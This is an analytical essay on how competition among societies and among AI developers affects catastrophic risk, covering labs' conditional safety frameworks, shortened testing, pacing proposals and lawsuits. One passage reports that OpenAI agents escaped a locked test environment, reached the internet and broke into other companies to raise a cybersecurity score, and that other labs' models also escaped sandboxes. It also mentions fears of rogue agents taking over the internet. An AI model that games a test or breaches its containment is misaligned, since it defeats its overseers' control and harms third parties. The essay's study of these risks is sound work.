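Hanson has the opposite worry, that societies now compete too little. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one dominant culture shared by the world's elites. In the past, a culture with harmful customs might die out in a famine or a war, and others would replace it. Peace and wealth have made this rare. Meanwhile, activists change customs quickly, for reasons that have little to do with whether the new customs help a society survive. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

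He compares cultures to species. He thinks features shared by a whole species evolve better when there are many small species, because a bad feature then harms one species while others survive without it. If there is only one culture, no other can replace it when it goes wrong, and nobody can see how a different one would have done.

His main evidence is falling birth rates. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on his argument, adds that mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness may be further signs. We would expect low birth rates in many countries at once if those countries shared a harmful custom. But contraception, longer education and city life could also lower birth rates in cultures that had never influenced each other. The evidence therefore supports the claim that societies are changing in similar ways better than the claim that a lack of competition is the cause.

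Societies can also correct mistakes without selection. A country can copy a neighbor's better policy, or use science to find one, while its culture survives. Copying requires neighbors that do things differently, though, so variety still helps. *Paradox of diversity* describes research suggesting that a moderate amount of contact may be best, because people with too little contact have few others to learn from, while too much makes them more alike.

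Hanson extends the worry to politics. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks whether global institutions would decay without rivals, and cites the costs that strict regulation has imposed on nuclear power and the repeated rise and fall of empires. Neither is strong evidence. Some of the spending that nuclear regulation required may have improved safety, and most empires had rivals when they fell, so their decline can't show what happens without rivals. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds that a world government might be effective but pursue bad goals. The forum post *Singleton* predicts that a world government would reduce the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, but warns that it could become a lasting tyranny.

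### Whether anyone can choose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi worries that competition will continue. He describes an "evolutionary future," in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their populations grew larger and won the fights over territory. Nobody had to make a mistake for this to happen, and a group that foresaw the result could not have stopped it alone.

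Assadi identifies three conditions that might let people choose: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, or defenses so strong that a society can safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that they are all missing. For example, someone might put the chance of no world government at 70 percent, the chance of no strong cooperation in that case at 60 percent, and the chance of no such defenses if both are missing at 80 percent. That person should put the chance of an evolutionary future at about 34 percent or more, provided humanity survives long enough to have one.

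This calculation shows how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility, not how likely it is. It also concerns lasting change rather than sudden disaster. But with rare catastrophes too, rivals who understand a danger may still be unable to act on it.

Assadi accepts that competition is weaker now than in most of history. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though he thinks this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. He thinks countries may lose the freedom to make such choices if economic growth stops and populations grow until most people are poor again.

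### Many rivals, few rivals or one world order

The four arguments lead to different expectations. Some entries in the table are inferences because none of the authors compares all three situations directly.

| | Many rivals | A few rivals | One world order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Costly competition, ending in conquest or joint collapse | The same | No rival to force spending, but none to take over after a collapse |
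| Hanson | Bad customs die out with the societies that hold them | Less variety and slower correction | Shared mistakes go uncorrected |
| Manheim | Each competitor spends too little on resilience | Dependence on the same few systems | Good global governance could reduce fragility |
| Assadi | Competition decides, unless rivals cooperate or defense is strong | The same | Leaders could choose, if their government lasted |

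Hanson and Assadi disagree about a world government partly because they want different things from it. Hanson judges a society's customs by whether they help it survive, while Assadi judges them by whether people would have chosen them. Farming, for example, meets only Hanson's standard, because it helped societies survive but people would not have chosen it.

How far a mistake spreads also matters. Suppose a society without rivals has a 10 percent chance of making a ruinous mistake each century, and competition raises this to 30 percent for each of ten rivals.

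| Arrangement | Chance that every society is ruined in a century |
|---|---|
| One society without rivals | 10% |
| Ten rivals, independent mistakes that ruin only the society making them | 0.0006% |
| Ten rivals that all make the same mistake together | 30% |
| Ten rivals, independent mistakes, any one of which ruins everybody | 97% |

Competition makes every society more careless, but rivalry among different societies is still by far the safest arrangement if each one suffers only from its own mistakes. Hanson's argument fits this situation best. If one society's mistake can destroy all the others, rivalry is the most dangerous arrangement, as in the unilateralist's curse, and selection can no longer favor careful societies.

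Tainter's and Hanson's worries can also both be justified. Countries could compete intensely for military and economic power while their leaders read the same research, hold similar beliefs and buy from the same suppliers. They would then face the pressures of rivalry but lack the protection that comes from being different from one another, as in the third row.

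## How AI developers have acted under competition

AI companies compete intensely, use similar methods, and watch each other closely. They publish rules for their own conduct, some of which describe what a company may do if a rival is less careful.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for AI that could cause severe harm. In April 2025 the company announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for such a change. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective."

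This reasoning works for some dangers. If a rival's model will help anyone make a biological weapon, people who want that help can use that model, and OpenAI's own filters then prevent few attacks. But precautions against losing control of a company's own AI remain useful whatever its rivals do. If two companies each run an independent 1 percent risk of such an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 2.0 percent. If one of them relaxes its precautions and doubles its risk, that chance rises to 3.0 percent. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a change, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

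Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they would achieve little unless other developers adopted them too. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on what others did.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the company separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company argues that if one developer paused while others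 continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason when he told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

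However, a footnote in the October 2024 version of the old policy already allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition when it announced the change. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible."

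Even a developer without rivals could not meet that standard, but it could wait until the standard became achievable. Anthropic would expect to fall behind its rivals if it waited. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of competition from the difficulty of the safeguards in this case.

Anthropic describes the dangers in detail, so it has not overlooked them. Its argument resembles the externality problem, but it also claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, one company's restraint still reduces the risk, though much less than a common rule would. But the model does not refute Anthropic's claim, because it leaves out the influence Anthropic hopes to have on its rivals by staying among the leaders.

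The new policy also includes commitments that apply if Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. Conditional restraint of this kind can be an equilibrium in the models, but it requires each company to know what the others are doing.

Outside reactions were mixed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organization GovAI, concluded that admitting constraints was better than keeping promises the company would not follow, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasized that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

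### Less time for testing

Developers have changed their practices as well as their rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the later model o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

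OpenAI's framework, which came out days later, relied more on automated tests. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report on the change, reports that the purpose was to speed up product development, but that OpenAI still used human testers.

Shorter testing isn't always less thorough. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that makes 100 attempts by hand has a 90 percent chance of missing it, while an automated test that makes 3,000 attempts has only a 5 percent chance. But an automated test can miss types of failure that its designers did not think of, and those may matter most with a new technology. The number of days alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the change made OpenAI's models more dangerous.

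Some companies also released models without first publishing a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate report, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. Outsiders could not check the results of any safety tests before the public started using these models, though this does not prove that either company skipped tests.

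Competition could explain both decisions, because a few weeks can matter in a race. But the developers may also have wanted to save effort on reports that customers rarely read, and a monopolist might want the same.

Rapid development can weaken testing even if no company shortens a test. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone with dangerous biology. It reported that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company in this position must either slow its releases or rely on evidence about an older model.

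OpenAI revealed that in July 2026 its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

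The pause suggests that OpenAI had misjudged the danger. If it had already known how likely such a breach was and accepted the risk, the breach would have given it little reason to change course. But the incident drew the attention of customers, regulators and other companies, which made further carelessness more damaging to the company. A company that had understood the risk all along might have paused for that reason.

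Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped testing environments that summer, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. These failures, all within a few months, appear correlated, but they are weak evidence that competition was the cause. The companies build similar models and give them similar tests, which they might also do without a race. Some may have discovered their incidents only because OpenAI's announcement led them to look.

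### Attempts to slow down

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They wanted the US government to support an international effort, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By early August, 1,324 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

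OpenAI supported the letter as a company. It said in a statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. Neither the letter nor the statement committed any company to slowing down at the time.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI breach could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

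Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step in his plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Such evaluators could make other agreements easier to verify, which matters because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

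Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarized it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and no Chinese developer signed it.

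Audits help most when a company has misjudged a danger, because an outsider may notice what the company missed. They help less when a company understands a danger but has a reason to accept it, which is why Gan expects the Accord not to slow the race. This could change if the Accord gained legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering that option.

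On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and better protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

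Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pretraining delay will barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. His group, the AI Futures Project, used its forecasting model to estimate the effects of several measures.

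| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The first delay is so short because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

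These figures measure delays in capability, not reductions in risk. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the risk could fall even though the model arrives almost as soon. Outsiders can't yet tell whether that will happen. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage. In that case, the company would have given up little by delaying.

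### Objections and resignations

Critics see self-interest in the calls to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would benefit from rules that ought to restrain them. Testing requirements, for example, might cost a large company little but keep a small rival out of the market.

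A rule that benefits companies financially may or may not make anyone safer. In some of the race models, companies earn more on average under a common limit because it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. A better test is which companies the rule would burden. Waiting periods for the most advanced AI models would mainly restrict the leaders, while expensive licenses for every developer would mainly hurt newcomers.

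On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

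A safety agreement and a cartel can look alike to customers, since both may delay better products. They would differ in what the companies agreed to restrict. An agreement would be easier to defend as a safety measure if it covered only dangerous training and left companies free to compete on price. The lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to coordinate, whatever its legal merits.

Some employees thought the companies were doing too little. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down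 when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Both men had seen more of their companies' work than most critics, so their warnings deserve some weight. But satisfied employees rarely make public statements, so resignations like these may make discontent look more common than it is. Neither resignation shows that rivals caused the problem, since a broken culture could also come from poor management or rapid growth.

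Resignations can also change a company by changing who works there. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers are very worried about catastrophe, and 50 of them leave while everyone else stays. The worried share falls from 10 to about 5 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The company may then become less careful without anyone deciding that it should. Two departures are far too few to show that this has happened, but figures on who joins and leaves could show it.

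### Pressure towards care

Competition for staff may also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He calls this a "Race to the Top," though he accepts that commercial competition also creates a race to the bottom.

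Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that job candidates may also praise whatever they think the company wants to hear. In a better-documented example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Governments in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. Companies can evidently copy a rival's precautions as well as its haste. But by early 2026 all three companies had written that some safeguards might depend on what their rivals did.

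Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a drawback. A company can influence others more when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. He also considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

Legal liability gives companies another reason to be careful. Amodei wants them to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. Liability should matter most for accidents whose damages a company could pay. Amodei fears that a large group of rogue agents could cause at least ten times the roughly $20 billion in damage that Trout thought commercial insurers could cover, so victims could bear much of the loss. After a worse catastrophe, there might be no courts left to award damages.

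### Separating rivalry from optimism and cost

The length of Anthropic's waiting period may be the best evidence that rivalry influences the company. Amodei recommends that the law require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks before the announcement.

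The same person proposed both periods at the same time, presumably with the same estimate of the danger, so misjudging the danger cannot easily explain the gap between them. The main difference is that a law would make Anthropic's rivals wait too. Each company would then fall less far behind its rivals by waiting, and the wait would reduce the shared danger more.

The gap of 46 to 76 days is only a rough measure of competitive pressure. Anthropic may lengthen its own period, and a company gives up little by recommending a long wait that is not yet law. A legal period might also need to be longer to give a government agency time to assess each model.

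A company can warn publicly about a danger and still misjudge it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If the company has an even chance of being first, then by its own estimate continuing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to 70 percent. It may therefore race because it is worried. Its rival may believe the same about itself, and they cannot both be right. This is optimism in Trout's sense, which is optimism about one's own risk.

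The commenter also reports that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at around 15 to 25 percent. A risk that large isn't rare, so Amodei's conduct may be weak evidence of how companies treat a one-in-a-thousand risk.

To show that rivalry drove a decision, an investigator would need to find that the decision changed when a rival's position changed and little else did. For example, a company might cancel the last two weeks of a test the day after a competitor announced a release, without learning anything new about its own model. It might also test for longer whenever it had a clear lead. If the cause was optimism, the company's internal forecasts would tend to understate the number of safety failures, even for models with no close competitor. If the cause was cost, the company would skip expensive precautions whether or not a rival was close, and adopt them once they became cheaper.

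Most of this evidence would be in private schedules, risk estimates and messages between managers. Congressional investigators obtained such records from Boeing only after two crashes. If the subscribers' lawsuit gets far enough, the court might order AI companies to hand over similar records before any catastrophe.
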